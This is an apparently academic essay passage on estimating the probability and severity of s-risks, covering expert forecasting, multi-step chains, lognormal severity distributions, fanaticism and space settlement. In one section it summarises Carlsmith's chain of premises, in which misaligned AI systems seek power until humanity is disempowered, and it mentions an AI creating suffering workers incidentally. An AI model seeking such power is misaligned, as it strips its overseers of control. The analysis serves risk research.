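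The forecast depends largely on which precedents are chosen. The cases also influence each other. People who have learned from the abolition of slavery may recognise the next injustice sooner, so past frequencies could overestimate the risk. They could also underestimate it, because advanced technology may make exploitation cheaper and resistance harder. All the precedents were confined to one planet, so extrapolating from them to astronomical suffering needs a separate argument.

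These cases are most useful for testing particular claims. Factory farming is a counterexample to the claim that societies always stop causing suffering once they know about it, and the abolition of slavery is a counterexample to the claim that economic dependence makes reform impossible. Neither gives a percentage, but each can change the probability an assessor assigns to a step in a scenario.

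### Asking experts

When records are lacking, researchers usually rely on judgement. Beard and colleagues found that 45% of their sources depended at least partly on opinion, including every source on AI. Tonn and Stiefel (2013) had already concluded that none of the existing estimates of high extinction risk came from a rigorous method suited to the task.

Evidential reasoning can make even one person's judgement more informative. The assessor considers one piece of evidence at a time and divides their belief into support for a claim, support for its opposite, and a remainder that the evidence leaves open. For example, the history of farming might give 20% support to the claim that people will neglect suffering digital workers and 5% to the opposite claim, leaving 75% undecided. A formal rule then combines the results from each piece of evidence. A critic can dispute the 20% without rejecting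 the whole estimate.

The largest attempt to compare groups of forecasters on extinction was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting ordinary events. They first made forecasts alone, then joined teams, exchanged arguments and revised their figures. The median expert put the probability of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap between the two groups' forecasts.

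The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years. A future in which the population grew while trillions of digital minds suffered would not have qualified. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers about the long-run effects of advanced AI, and the median respondent gave a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, with human extinction as the example. That category could include s-risks as well as extinction, so the survey provides no separate estimate for s-risks.

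The next survey could easily include a question about s-risks, but the answers would be hard to evaluate. Beard and colleagues report that superforecasters become much less accurate when predicting more than 12 months ahead. Giving more weight to people who predict next year's events well might help, but there is no obvious way to measure how that skill carries over to events centuries away. The choice of experts also matters. Few people work explicitly on s-risks, and many of them do so because they already consider the danger serious. Cremer and Kemp's complaint about a narrow group of estimators applies here too.

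Structured discussion can reduce some of these problems. In the Delphi technique, experts answer the same questions over several rounds. After each round, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons, and people with extreme views have to justify them. Anonymity lets participants change their minds without publicly giving in to a famous colleague. For s-risks, the panel should include animal scientists, historians of slavery, philosophers of mind and economists, most of whom have never written about s-risks.

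The facilitator also has to get the experts to take the question seriously. When David Manheim asked infectious disease specialists about a natural disease that would kill a billion people, they tended to reject the idea. He pointed to other natural catastrophes, asked for a fundamental reason why a disease could not be one, and discussed what properties such a disease would need. The specialists then gave useful answers, and only one still thought the event impossible, but they refused to let him quote them because they feared for their reputations. That fear would probably be stronger if the question were about the pain of digital minds.

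Prediction markets suit many s-risks better than they suit human extinction, because people would still be alive to collect on a winning bet. But few investors would wait centuries for a payout, and the money might be of little use to someone living under permanent tyranny. Beard and colleagues recommend markets on related events that would happen sooner. For s-risks, traders could bet on the number of animals in factory farms in 2040, or on whether any country will have a law against causing pain to software by then.

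### Two guesses about s-risks

Published probabilities for s-risks are very rare. The Center for Reducing Suffering, which focuses on s-risks, still lists "how likely is a severe s-risk?" among its open research questions. Tomasik gives a 70% estimate, but on a different question, whether space colonisation would cause more suffering than it prevents. The clearest other statements are two comparisons without numbers, which seem to conflict.

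80,000 Hours guesses that outcomes worse than extinction are very unlikely, and much less likely than extinction itself. Daniel argues in a talk that s-risks are "not much more unlikely" than extinction caused by AI, and later makes the same comparison with existential risks from AI in general.

Daniel and 80,000 Hours could both be right if they mean different outcomes. In a hypothetical example, there is a 30% chance of a very populous future, and a tenth of such futures contain severe suffering on a cosmic scale, so the chance of that suffering is 3%. If only a tenth of the futures with such suffering are bad enough overall to be worse than extinction, the chance of one of those is 0.3%. With a 4% chance of extinction from AI and a 5% chance of extinction from any cause, Daniel's s-risks, at 3%, are almost as likely as extinction from AI, while the outcomes 80,000 Hours has in mind, at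 0.3%, are much less likely than extinction from any cause.

80,000 Hours recognises that how likely s-risks are depends largely on how they are defined. But the definition doesn't explain the whole disagreement, because Daniel also introduces s-risks as outcomes worse than extinction, and on that definition the two positions conflict.

Daniel mainly argues that s-risks require no technology beyond what people concerned about AI already expect. The most important technologies are artificial sentience, which most theories in the philosophy of mind allow in principle, and superintelligent AI. He considers it very unlikely that anyone will create huge numbers of suffering minds on purpose, and worries more about incidental s-risks, such as an AI system that creates suffering workers to help it make paperclips. He also suspects that we underestimate the likelihood of unprecedented events, because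 we judge likelihood partly by how easily an example comes to mind.

These are good reasons not to dismiss s-risks, but they don't show that s-risks are about as likely as extinction. If superintelligent AI has a 50% chance of appearing, neither extinction nor an s-risk that depends on it can be more than 50% likely, but one might still be 10% likely and the other 0.01%. For superintelligence to lead to an s-risk, artificial minds must be able to suffer, somebody or something must create vast numbers of them, and their lives must contain severe pain. Daniel places the burden of proof on anyone who worries about existential risk from AI but not about s-risks, and these extra conditions are a reasonable answer.

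In contrast, 80,000 Hours suggests that there may be strong incentives to prevent s-risks, because agents generally seek happiness and avoid suffering. This is reassuring about agents who can protect themselves, but pigs also try to avoid suffering and are still kept in factory farms. On the other side, 80,000 Hours also mentions that a flourishing future may need many things at once, such as happiness, justice and beauty, while a terrible one may need much less.

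Neither side's arguments are strong enough to support a particular figure. Daniel's comparison would be uncertain even if he were right, because the median expert's estimate of the probability of extinction from AI in the 2022 tournament was about eight times the median superforecaster's.

### Chains of steps

Another way to estimate an unprecedented event is to divide it into steps. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this for existential risk from AI. In the version given by Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the steps are as follows, with 2070 as the deadline:

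1. Powerful AI systems that can pursue goals become possible and affordable.
2. People have strong incentives to build them.
3. Systems with the intended goals are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
4. Some misaligned systems seek power over humans in ways that have a large impact.
5. This grows until humanity has lost all its power.
6. The loss is an existential catastrophe.

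A critic can say exactly where the argument fails. Thorstad, for example, objects that a system might find power useful without pursuing it regardless of the consequences. He notes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it. He thinks the usual arguments do not show that AI systems would pursue power even if it meant disempowering everyone.

To assess an s-risk, one could keep the first five steps and replace the sixth with "the systems then cause astronomical suffering". The new step is much harder to satisfy. Many people would call the complete loss of human power an existential catastrophe almost by definition, but a system that had taken control might create no minds.

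The probability of a whole chain is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each estimated on the assumption that all the earlier steps have happened. Five steps at 40% each give 0.4⁵, or about 1%. Carlsmith states his premises in this conditional form, while Thorstad removes the conditions for his own purposes. Multiplying the probabilities of Thorstad's versions would generally give the wrong answer.

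Suppose we give even odds that future governments will be competent. Each of the five steps has a 10% chance if they are and a 70% chance if they are not, so the average for any single step is 40%. Treating the steps as independent puts the chance of all five at 0.4⁵, or about 1%. The actual chance is the average of 0.1⁵ and 0.7⁵, which is 8.4%, about eight times higher. If the first four steps happen, the governments are almost certainly incompetent, so the fifth has a chance of nearly 70% rather than 40%.

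A long list of steps can also make almost anything look improbable. Ten steps at 80% each give a combined probability of only 11%. If some of the steps overlap, or the outcome could happen without them, this estimate will be too low. Leaving out other routes has the same effect. Three independent routes to an s-risk, at 1% each, give a total of about 3%. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that blocking one pathway to extinction shows little about the overall risk until somebody has examined the alternatives and their shared weaknesses.

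Other errors make the estimate too high. The assessor may forget a step that would usually stop the process, such as a court ruling that bans painful training. A detailed story may seem more likely than a vague one, though each added detail can only make it less likely. When people list routes separately, they may count the same future several times. If the three routes at 1% always occurred together, the total would be 1% rather than 3%.

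Even estimates that use the same steps can differ by more than seven orders of magnitude. Beard and colleagues describe two such estimates of the chance that research on modified influenza viruses would start a pandemic. Both considered the same two steps, a laboratory infection followed by a failure of containment. Researchers in that field have records of actual laboratory accidents, but those who study s-risks have no comparable records.

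Averaging the opinions of several people at each step introduces a further error. Suppose one expert gives two steps 90% and 10%, another gives them 10% and 90%, and a third gives each 50%. Multiplying each expert's two figures gives 9%, 9% and 25%, with a median of 9%. But the median for each step is 50%, and multiplying those gives 25%. A survey should therefore ask each expert about every step and calculate that expert's overall probability before combining the answers.

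Fault trees and Bayesian networks handle some of these problems. A fault tree starts from the final outcome and works backwards, with an "and" gate where several conditions must all hold and an "or" gate where any one is enough. For the industry of digital workers, an "and" gate would join painful training and mass copying, while an "or" gate would join customers' ignorance and indifference. A Bayesian network can also represent a common cause, such as incompetent government, that affects many steps. But a condition that depends on five yes-or-no causes needs 32 probabilities. For s-risks almost all of these would be guesses, and readers couldn't criticise a large network of them, so a small fault tree that they can check is probably better.

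### When the argument is wrong

A chain may produce a tiny number, such as one in a billion. Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out that the chance of a mistake in the argument is often far greater than that. If *A* means that the argument is sound, the probability of a catastrophe *X* is

*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* if *A*) × *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* if not *A*) × *P*(not *A*)

Suppose an argument puts the risk at one in a billion but has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that the risk is one in ten thousand if it is. The second part of the formula is then one in ten million, a hundred times the original estimate. Making the argument's calculation more precise would hardly change the total.

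Physicists faced this problem when critics worried that a collider at Brookhaven might create a particle of "strange matter" that would consume the Earth. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) lists five conditions for such a disaster and says physicists generally find the theoretical arguments against the first three convincing. As a separate check, physicists used the survival of the Moon and the observed rate of supernovae to put upper limits on the risk. One group calculated that the chance of disaster was at most 2 × 10⁻⁸ over the collider's ten-year life, and claimed it would be safe to run for 500 million years. Kent replied that the same limit allowed a high probability of destroying the Earth over that period.

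He also emphasises that a limit is not an estimate, since the true risk might be zero, and he doubts that the limits mean much unless we know how confident to be in the assumptions behind them.

The same reasoning applies to anyone who dismisses s-risks because they seem to require a long chain of unlikely steps. Ten steps with a 10% chance each give a probability of one in ten billion. But if there is a 10% chance that this estimate missed an easier route, and that route would make the risk one in a thousand, the total probability is about one in ten thousand, which is a million times higher.

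The correction can also reduce an estimate. Suppose the probability of an s-risk is 20% if an argument is sound and 1% if it is not, and there is an even chance that it is sound. The estimate then falls from 20% to 10.5%. In both examples, the result depends heavily on the probability that applies if the argument fails. The physicists could base that probability on the Moon's survival through 4.5 billion years of natural collisions, but for s-risks it has to come from imperfect precedents or judgement.

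## Estimating how bad it would be

Extinction either happens or doesn't, so an assessor mostly needs to know its probability. Suffering, however, varies in amount. In *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, Knutsson (2025) describes an extreme s-risk as a world of nothing but torment and slaughter, then points out that a less horrible world can still be horrible. "A 1% chance of an s-risk" could therefore refer to futures whose amounts of suffering differ a millionfold. The assessor needs a distribution that gives a probability for each possible level of severity.

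### The inputs

The amount of suffering in an outcome depends on how many beings suffer at a time (*N*), how many years this goes on (*D*) and how intense the suffering is on average (*I*). Expected suffering is then

*p₁N₁D₁I₁* + *p₂N₂D₂I₂* + … + *pₙNₙDₙIₙ*

where *p* is the probability of each outcome. The multiplication has to come before the averaging. Suppose two futures are equally likely. In one, 10¹⁰ minds suffer at intensity 100, and in the other, 10¹⁵ minds suffer at intensity 1, both for a year. Expected suffering is about 5 × 10¹⁴ units. An assessor who averaged the numbers and the intensities separately, and then multiplied the averages, would get a total fifty times too high.

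*N* has the widest range. Knutsson calls the ability to create vast numbers of new beings a basic risk factor, because a fixed population could suffer only so much even if its members lived for a very long time. We can estimate rough upper limits on *N* from physics and economics, but not how many beings anyone would choose to create. *D* depends on how long a bad system could resist reform. For digital minds, we should measure it in experienced time, because a mind that runs a thousand times faster than a brain would experience a thousand years in one calendar year.

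### Which beings can suffer

Even today's suffering is hard to estimate. Many people call factory farming by far the largest source of human-caused suffering. In *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes* (2021), Baumann doubts that this is clear once we consider industrial fishing, insect farming and the animals that humans harm by accident. The ranking depends heavily on whether fish and insects can suffer, and how much.

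An assessor can handle the doubt by multiplying *N* by the probability that the beings are sentient. If there is a 10% chance that 10¹⁵ digital workers can feel pain, the expected number of sufferers is 10¹⁴. That figure is useful for comparing risks, but it cannot be the actual number if the workers all have the same design, because then either all of them can suffer or none can. The assessor should keep these two cases separate, because a good test for sentience would show which one is real, and a government might act very differently in each.

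If two assessors put the chance of sentience at 10% and 0.1%, their estimates of expected suffering will differ a hundredfold, even if they agree about everything else. They may also disagree about intensity, since a sentient being could feel only faint pains or pains worse than any human has felt.

### Comparing extreme and mild suffering

No instrument measures intensity in units that apply to every mind. An assessor might infer the ratio between two intensities from people's choices. If someone would accept up to a hundred hours of headache to avoid one hour of a kidney stone, the kidney stone is a hundred times as intense for that person. However, the same person might give a different answer during the kidney stone, and animals such as hens can't answer the question at all. The Center for Reducing Suffering's list of open problems includes what, if anything, we can conclude from such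 trade-offs.

Some philosophers deny that any exchange rate exists between mild and extreme suffering. On a lexical view, certain extreme forms of suffering are worse than any amount of mild pain. A reader's comment under *S-risk FAQ* shows the appeal of this view by comparing 7 billion cases of torture with pinpricks in an unimaginably large number of otherwise blissful lives. Simply adding up the suffering implies that the pinpricks are worse, which the reader considers clearly wrong. The reader avoids this conclusion by counting the bliss as well, but a lexical view also avoids it.

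The usual objection to the lexical view is a sequence of comparisons. A year of agony for one person seems less bad than a year of very slightly milder agony for a thousand people. That in turn seems less bad than a year of something slightly milder again for a million. After enough steps the pain is a pinprick, and if each step makes things worse, the pinpricks are worse than the agony. To avoid this conclusion, a defender of the lexical view must find a step where a slight drop in intensity outweighs any increase in numbers. The Center for Reducing Suffering asks whether that step could be the one from unbearable to bearable pain. This is more plausible than an arbitrary point on a scale, but the boundary may itself be blurred.

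A lexical view changes the formula, because the assessor must keep one total for extreme suffering and another for the rest, and use the second only to break ties. The choice between a lexical view and one that allows trade-offs may matter less in practice. The Center for Reducing Suffering suggests that if we expect extreme suffering to be common enough, many views that allow trade-offs also imply that we should concentrate on it.

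### Whether the worst outcomes dominate

The most useful thing to know about the distribution is whether a few terrible outcomes account for most of the total.

| Outcome | Probability | Severity | Contribution | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 10% | 1 | 0.1 | 1% |
| Very bad | 1% | 100 | 1 | 9% |
| Worst | 0.01% | 100,000 | 10 | 90% |

In this example, an assessor who ignored the worst class because it was so unlikely would leave out nine-tenths of the expected harm. But if the severity of the worst class is 1,000 instead of 100,000, its contribution falls to 0.1 and its share to about 8%, while the very bad class accounts for 83%.

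Nobody can estimate the severity of the worst futures to within a factor of 100. The first task is to narrow that range by asking whether so many minds could exist, whether they could suffer so intensely and whether the situation would last. A foundation that skipped this step might spend its whole budget on the wrong class. Foundations also need to know which classes they can affect. As Baumann notes, some scenarios may contain a great deal of suffering precisely because it is hard to prevent. Even on the table's figures, a measure that eliminated a third of the very bad class would do more good than one that eliminated 3% of the worst.

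Baumann's 2021 analysis asks how far real expectations resemble the table. He offers several possible tests for saying that the worst outcomes dominate:

- the worst 1% of outcomes account for more than half of expected suffering;
- the worst 5% account for more than 80%;
- the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that economists usually apply to incomes, is at least 0.75. (For global income it is between 0.61 and 0.68.)

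He thinks it plausible to treat future suffering as the product of many independent factors, such as the degree of cooperation and the distribution of values. Its severity would then follow a lognormal distribution, which means that the logarithm of severity follows a bell curve. The results depend on the spread of that curve, σ, and the table gives the shares for three values of σ.

| σ | One standard deviation multiplies severity by | Share of worst 10% | Share of worst 5% | Share of worst 1% | Gini coefficient |
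|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 39% | 26% | 9% | 0.52 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 76% | 64% | 37% | 0.84 |
| 3 | 20 | 96% | 91% | 75% | 0.97 |

With σ at 2, the distribution passes the Gini test but fails the other two, so the answer depends partly on how "dominate" is defined. Vinding's guess that most future suffering lies in the worst 10% of outcomes holds at a much lower σ, anything above about 1.3.

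Baumann began with other fields. Like Vinding, he found that wars and natural disasters have heavy tails, which supports concentrating on the severe cases. Yet few people plan for an earthquake that kills half of humanity, and police forces spend a large part of their budgets, but not all, on the worst crimes. He then asked whether future suffering is different. Most futures probably contain almost no suffering compared with the physical maximum, so some outcomes could be many orders of magnitude worse. Researchers have also described mechanisms that could produce such outcomes, including threats between powerful agents, though Baumann considers it very unlikely that anyone will carry out threats on a large scale. He concluded that a significant fraction of resources should go to the worst cases and the rest to other outcomes.

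That conclusion may be too moderate given Baumann's own figures. He says it is unclear whether expected suffering varies by more than about six orders of magnitude between different states of the world. If a range that wide covers the middle 95% of a lognormal distribution, σ is about 3.5 and the worst 1% of outcomes account for 88% of the total. If it covers the middle 99.9%, σ is about 2.1 and their share is 41%. He doesn't say how much of the distribution the range covers, and his advice depends on it.

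Baumann also warns that the distribution of expected suffering can be very unequal for reasons that don't help anyone make decisions. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the universe contains a million times more minds than we think, whatever we do. Over 99.9% of expected suffering would then lie in the large universe, but this would be no reason to choose one policy over another. He therefore prefers to compare states of the world at a particular time, such as when civilisation settles into a stable form. For each state, the assessor estimates how much suffering would follow, averaging over big unknowns like the size of the universe.

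Baumann thinks studying specific scenarios is worthwhile if the worst outcomes dominate, and otherwise favours strategies that help across many scenarios. But he credits Vinding with the point that someone can believe in a heavy tail and still prefer broad strategies, because the worst outcomes may be ones nobody has imagined. That seems right, and it is another reason to work on risk factors.

### How large the future could be

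Existential risk researchers have already estimated how many beings the future could hold. Bostrom estimates 10¹⁶ lives if humanity stays on Earth. If humanity settles the accessible universe, his lower bound is 10³⁴ years of biological human life. If most future minds run on computers, the bound rises to 10⁵⁴ years of experience, or 10⁵² lives of ordinary length.

He then gives that last figure only a 1% chance of being correct, and considers reducing existential risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰. He says this is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, or 10²⁰ lives, but 10⁵² × 0.01 × 10⁻²⁰ is 10³⁰. His argument still holds, since either value is far greater than that of anything else we could do, though it is a little worrying that an error of a factor of ten billion doesn't affect it.

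An assessor of s-risks can also use these estimates as upper limits on the number of victims. They have the same weakness in this use, because they are based on what the universe could support rather than what anyone will build.

### Thorstad's criticisms of the arithmetic

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) accepts for the sake of argument that more happy lives are better and that we should maximise expected value. He argues that the usual calculations still greatly overestimate the value of reducing existential risk.

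A simple model in Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* shows why it matters to account for background risk. Suppose each century of human life is worth *v* and carries a chance *r* of extinction. Surviving this century is then worth *v*/*r*, counting this century and all those that may follow. If *r* is 20%, survival is worth 5*v*, so halving this century's risk to 10% gains a tenth of 5*v*, or half a century's worth. If *r* is 2%, survival is worth 50*v*, and halving this century's risk to 1% gains a hundredth of 50*v*, again half a century's worth. Eliminating this century's risk altogether could never be worth more than *v*.

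People who say that extinction risk is high therefore weaken their own case for astronomical stakes. The stakes are larger if later centuries are more valuable, but they still shrink as risk rises. If value grows with the square of time, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth nearly 50,000 present centuries when the risk is a constant 0.2% per century, but only 4.5 when it is 20%. The pessimist's best reply is what Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that the present danger is temporary and that humanity will become permanently very safe if it survives the next few centuries. He considers it poorly supported.

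The correction also affects practical comparisons. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of spending $250 billion to reduce biological extinction risk by 1%. Under their most favourable assumptions, this saves a year of life for between 12.5 cents and $5. With a background risk of 20% per century, Thorstad puts the cost at $50 to $200. If the spending reduces biological risk only in this century, the cost is $250 to $1,000, compared with about $100 for the best work in global health.

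This criticism applies equally to s-risks. If an industry of suffering minds has a 5% chance each century of ending through reform, it lasts 20 centuries on average. If the whole civilisation also has a 20% chance each century of dying out, the industry lasts about four. The very worst outcomes therefore require a civilisation that is hard to destroy as well as hard to reform, and an assessor who expects humanity's successors to be fragile should expect most s-risks to be short-lived.

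**Treating risk over all time as something we control.** Bostrom's 10⁻⁸ is a change in the chance of surviving a billion years. For even a 10⁻⁸ chance of surviving that long, humanity would need to cut the risk per century to roughly two in a million, and many longtermists put this century's risk at 15–20%. The seemingly tiny reduction would therefore be an enormous achievement, which later generations would have to maintain. Similarly, preventing a cruel industry this century doesn't prevent someone from building another in the next. The large claims in both literatures need some form of lock-in, so that one decision can affect many later centuries.

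**Ignoring population dynamics.** Human beings don't multiply until they fill all the available space. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which current fertility trends leave only 20 to 30 billion people still to be born, while an illustration by the philosopher William MacAskill uses 5 × 10¹⁶. Space settlement could also be slower than enthusiasts assume. If each colony takes a thousand years to mature before it sends out settlers, humanity expands at about 0.5% of the speed of light instead of the 10% used in a model by Christian Tarsney. In that model, reducing extinction risk beats a good global health programme only if the risk is below about 1.3% per century. With slower settlement, the risk has to be below about 0.15%.

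This criticism applies fully to s-risks with human victims, but it is much weaker for animals and digital minds. Farmers decide how many hens to breed, and the owners of digital workers will decide how many copies to run. Thorstad himself observes that digital populations designed to value expansion could come much closer to the physical limits than humans would.

His models also leave out catastrophes that humanity survives, partly because on many views comparatively little value would remain afterwards. This simplification doesn't work for s-risks, because assessing them requires estimating how much disvalue would follow.

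Baumann's *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks* (2020) raises a further difficulty for both literatures. In a very large future, a vast number of individuals will shape the outcome, so each will have only a tiny share of the influence. If 10²⁰ people have an equal say in the fate of 10²⁰ people, each is responsible on average for the fate of one, which cancels out the astronomical stakes. Baumann replies that we may not have an equal say, because we can influence our successors but they cannot influence us. This is a good reason to expect our share to be larger than average, but it doesn't establish how much larger.

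Finally, Thorstad argues that if researchers missed three such important factors, they have probably missed others. S-risk research has had fewer critics, so the assessor should expect it to contain more undiscovered mistakes.

### Tiny probabilities of enormous stakes

Someone might accept every figure so far and still refuse to act on the result. Philosophers call it fanatical to give up a certain, modest good for a minute chance of an enormous one. Bostrom's 10⁻²⁰ is open to this objection, and so is a proposal to give up a sure cure for a billion people's chronic pain for a 10⁻²⁰ chance of preventing misery across a galaxy. Baumann admits that there is "a fine line" between taking expected values seriously and fanaticism.

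The most direct reply is that the probabilities aren't tiny. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-negligible we should not ignore s-risks* argues that an s-risk could happen in many ways and that we have to avoid all of them. The mechanisms are also familiar, since tyrants have caused suffering on purpose and farming has caused it as a side effect. Supporters of work on extinction can reply similarly by citing forecasts of a several per cent chance of extinction this century.

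This answers only half of the objection, because even if an s-risk has a 1% chance of happening, a particular donor may be able to reduce that chance by only one in a trillion. But suppose a million donors can each reduce it by one in a billion, so that together they reduce it by one in a thousand. If each of them ignores small probabilities, nobody gives, and the group misses a reduction that no sensible person would dismiss.

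Even with one decision-maker, a rule for ignoring small probabilities can give different results depending on how finely the assessor divides the scenarios. Suppose the assessor treats any probability below one in a million as zero. The assessor would then ignore a thousand separate routes to an s-risk that each had a chance of one in two million, but would count them if they were grouped into a single scenario with a chance of about one in 2,000.

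Beckstead and Thomas show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every general theory of how to weigh tiny chances of enormous values has an unpleasant feature. Suppose you are certain to save one person from a year of agony. Somebody offers you a 99.9% chance of saving ten people instead, then a slightly smaller chance of saving a hundred, and so on. Each swap multiplies the number of people by ten and the chance by 0.999. After 20,000 swaps, you have about two chances in a billion of saving an absurdly large number of people, and you will almost certainly save nobody.

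If you would accept every swap, however long the series, your theory is "reckless". If at some point you refuse, however large the next gain is, it is "timid", because you pass up an unlimited benefit to avoid a tiny increase in risk. If you think each swap is an improvement but the last offer is worse than the first, you deny that "better than" is transitive.

*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) argues that the alternatives to fanaticism are worse. One alternative is that value levels off, so that no outcome is good or bad enough to outweigh a minute probability. But then the importance of preventing future agony may depend on how much agony there has already been, including in ancient Egypt, which nobody can now affect. Wilkinson has since defended a version of this argument against two critics. Levelling off seems especially hard to accept for suffering, because it implies that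 torturing one more person matters less when billions of others are already being tortured.

The opposite response is to distrust the theory. *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), a blog post prompted by Beckstead and Thomas's paradox, argues that formal decision theory breaks when the values are huge, and that people can sometimes set it aside without being irrational. Humans did without it for most of their history. Setting it aside seems reasonable for bets with a probability of 10⁻²⁰, where the inputs are meaningless. The argument is less persuasive for risks of one in a thousand, which people already buy insurance and build flood defences against.

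The objection that a probability is too small to matter applies to research on both existential risks and suffering risks. A participant in a discussion thread, *AMA Tobias Baumann Center for Reducing Suffering*, says that on many moral views a small chance of a magnificent future dominates the expected value of the future. Anyone who dismisses a small chance of a hellish future because it is small must also dismiss a small chance of a magnificent one. However, someone who is cautious about risk, and so gives extra weight to the worst possibilities, will be less willing to gamble on a magnificent future and more concerned about a hellish one.

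This caution has limits. The popular maximin rule, which is to choose the action with the best worst case, does not help because some chance of catastrophe remains whatever we do. Bostrom points out that if extinction could come at any moment, maximin implies that we should all start partying. Similarly, if a galaxy of misery is possible under every policy, maximin gives no reason to prefer a policy that makes it very unlikely over one that makes it likely.

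Instead of relying on sums, Knutsson considers who bears a risk, whether they agreed to it and what it is for. We may drive a little too fast to get an injured person to hospital, but not to give a passenger a thrill, even if the danger to pedestrians is the same. By this standard, exposing future beings to a small risk of extreme suffering could be wrong even if the expected total were modest. The standard doesn't rank risks exactly, but it also doesn't depend on whether the worst outcome is 1,000 or 100,000 times as bad as a milder one.

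An assessor who uses expected suffering can take the simple precaution of calculating the total with and without the least likely class, which contains the worst outcomes. In the earlier table, the total is 11.1 with that class and 1.1 without it. If a policy looks best either way, the assessor doesn't need to settle the dispute about tiny probabilities. If it looks best only with that class included, the assessor should tell the decision-maker so and present the evidence for the class's probability and severity.

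## Checking what an intervention does to both risks

A network of pandemic shelters could save humanity from extinction and still leave the survivors with a worse future. Knutsson points out that measures against one risk may increase another, so an assessor has to ask how a proposal affects existential risk and how it affects s-risk. Because the two kinds of risk overlap, it helps to limit the first question to extinction and the second, as with risk factors, to how much suffering to expect if some civilisation survives.

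The example of shelters shows why the second question needs that condition. Althaus and Gloor, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), suggest that a society rebuilding after a disaster might have worse values and more dangerous arms races than ours. Suppose shelters raise the chance of survival from 95% to 96%, and a rebuilt world would contain 150 units of suffering instead of the usual 100. Total expected suffering rises from 95 to 96.5 units. One unit of that increase comes from the higher chance of survival, and half a unit comes from the rebuilt world being worse. If we look only at futures with survivors, average suffering rises from 100 to about 100.5 units, so shelters make those futures slightly worse, but by much less than the change in the total suggests.

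### The lottery comparison

Althaus and Gloor compare preventing extinction to buying more lottery tickets, where each ticket is a possible future, and reducing s-risks to improving the tickets humanity already holds. A tiny share of tickets win what almost anyone would call a utopia. Other good tickets contain vast happiness and perhaps some serious suffering, and the bad ones contain suffering on an unprecedented scale.

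Whether a ticket is worth buying depends on the buyer's exchange rate, the amount of happiness they think it takes to make up for one unit of suffering. If the average ticket contains 30 units of happiness and 10 of suffering, someone with an exchange rate of 2 should want it, but someone with a rate of 5 should not. If work on s-risks halves the suffering, the ratio of happiness to suffering rises from 3 to 6, and both should want the ticket. Reducing s-risks can therefore give people with suffering-focused views a reason to support human survival.

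The comparison separates the number of tickets from their contents, but the shelters changed both. Althaus and Gloor also mention greater global stability, which plausibly makes humanity more likely to survive and improves the future if it does. Some work on AI safety may do both too.

The comparison doesn't entitle a pessimist to destroy tickets, which belong to everyone. Althaus and Gloor, like Tomasik, want people worried about s-risks to compromise with supporters of space settlement. Their reasons are that values differ and that the two groups have a better chance together against people who don't care about the long-term future.

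### The dispute over space settlement

The argument for settling space usually starts from the risk of extinction. Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, argues that a catastrophe can wipe out humanity only by reaching every group of humans, and that distant settlements make this much less likely. He admits that settlements offer little protection against a hostile superintelligence, which could probably follow people anywhere, and that the same money might buy more safety if spent on something else. Kovic (2021), in *Risks of space colonization*, gives another reason, that settlement could allow more people to live decent lives.

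Torres (2018), in *Why we should think twice about colonizing space*, reached the opposite conclusion, that settlement could make the annihilation of humanity more likely. In a longer paper the same year, Torres argued that it would also create s-risks. The philosopher John Danaher reconstructs the paper's main argument in *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018):

1. Keeping the peace in space requires some common authority.
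2. Nobody can build an authority that works across interstellar distances.
3. If humanity settles space, it therefore cannot rule out a catastrophic war.

The first premise comes from Thomas Hobbes, who thought that people without a government fight for resources, for reputation and out of fear, and that each attack gives others a reason to strike first. For the second premise, Torres argues that colonists would evolve or redesign themselves into different species whose emotions other colonies couldn't understand, and that vast distances would make shared institutions almost impossible.

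These conditions also weaken deterrence, especially if colonies have enormously powerful weapons. A threat of retaliation works only on a rival who understands it and wants to survive. Torres imagines colonists who decide to end all suffering by killing every creature that can suffer, and the threat of death would hardly stop them. Torres adds that distant colonies may not be democracies or trade with one another, so the theories that democracies rarely fight each other and that trading partners rarely do may not apply. On this view of space colonization, "the longer the delay, the better".

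Danaher answers that distance also removes reasons to fight. Hobbes's trap requires scarce resources and a threatening neighbour, and a colony 200 light years away provides neither. A crowded Earth might be more dangerous. He also dislikes arguments that demand extreme caution because of a barely plausible story, since the same reasoning could lead people to attack each other over speculative threats.

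Ćirković (2019), in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, replies to Torres at greater length. His objections vary in quality.

Ćirković argues that aggression comes from natural selection, so minds that copy themselves and design their own descendants would probably lose that aggression. But selection can continue without biology, because the colonies that expand fastest will have the most descendants. He relies on this when he says that an agent devoted to making spaceships would spread its values further than one devoted to making paperclips.

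Torres mentions weapons that could destroy a galaxy. Ćirković calculates that scattering the stars of the Milky Way would take tens of millions of years and more energy than converting the entire mass of 3,000 suns would release. This rules out such a weapon, but an attacker would need far less energy to kill everyone on one planet.

An invading fleet would travel for years, giving the defenders time to prepare. The defenders could also destroy whatever the invaders had come to steal, and the invaders could get the same resources from billions of undefended stars. Fanatics who wanted to spread an ideology could send it by radio. This logistical objection seems to be his best, and it makes wars of conquest between stars look unlikely.

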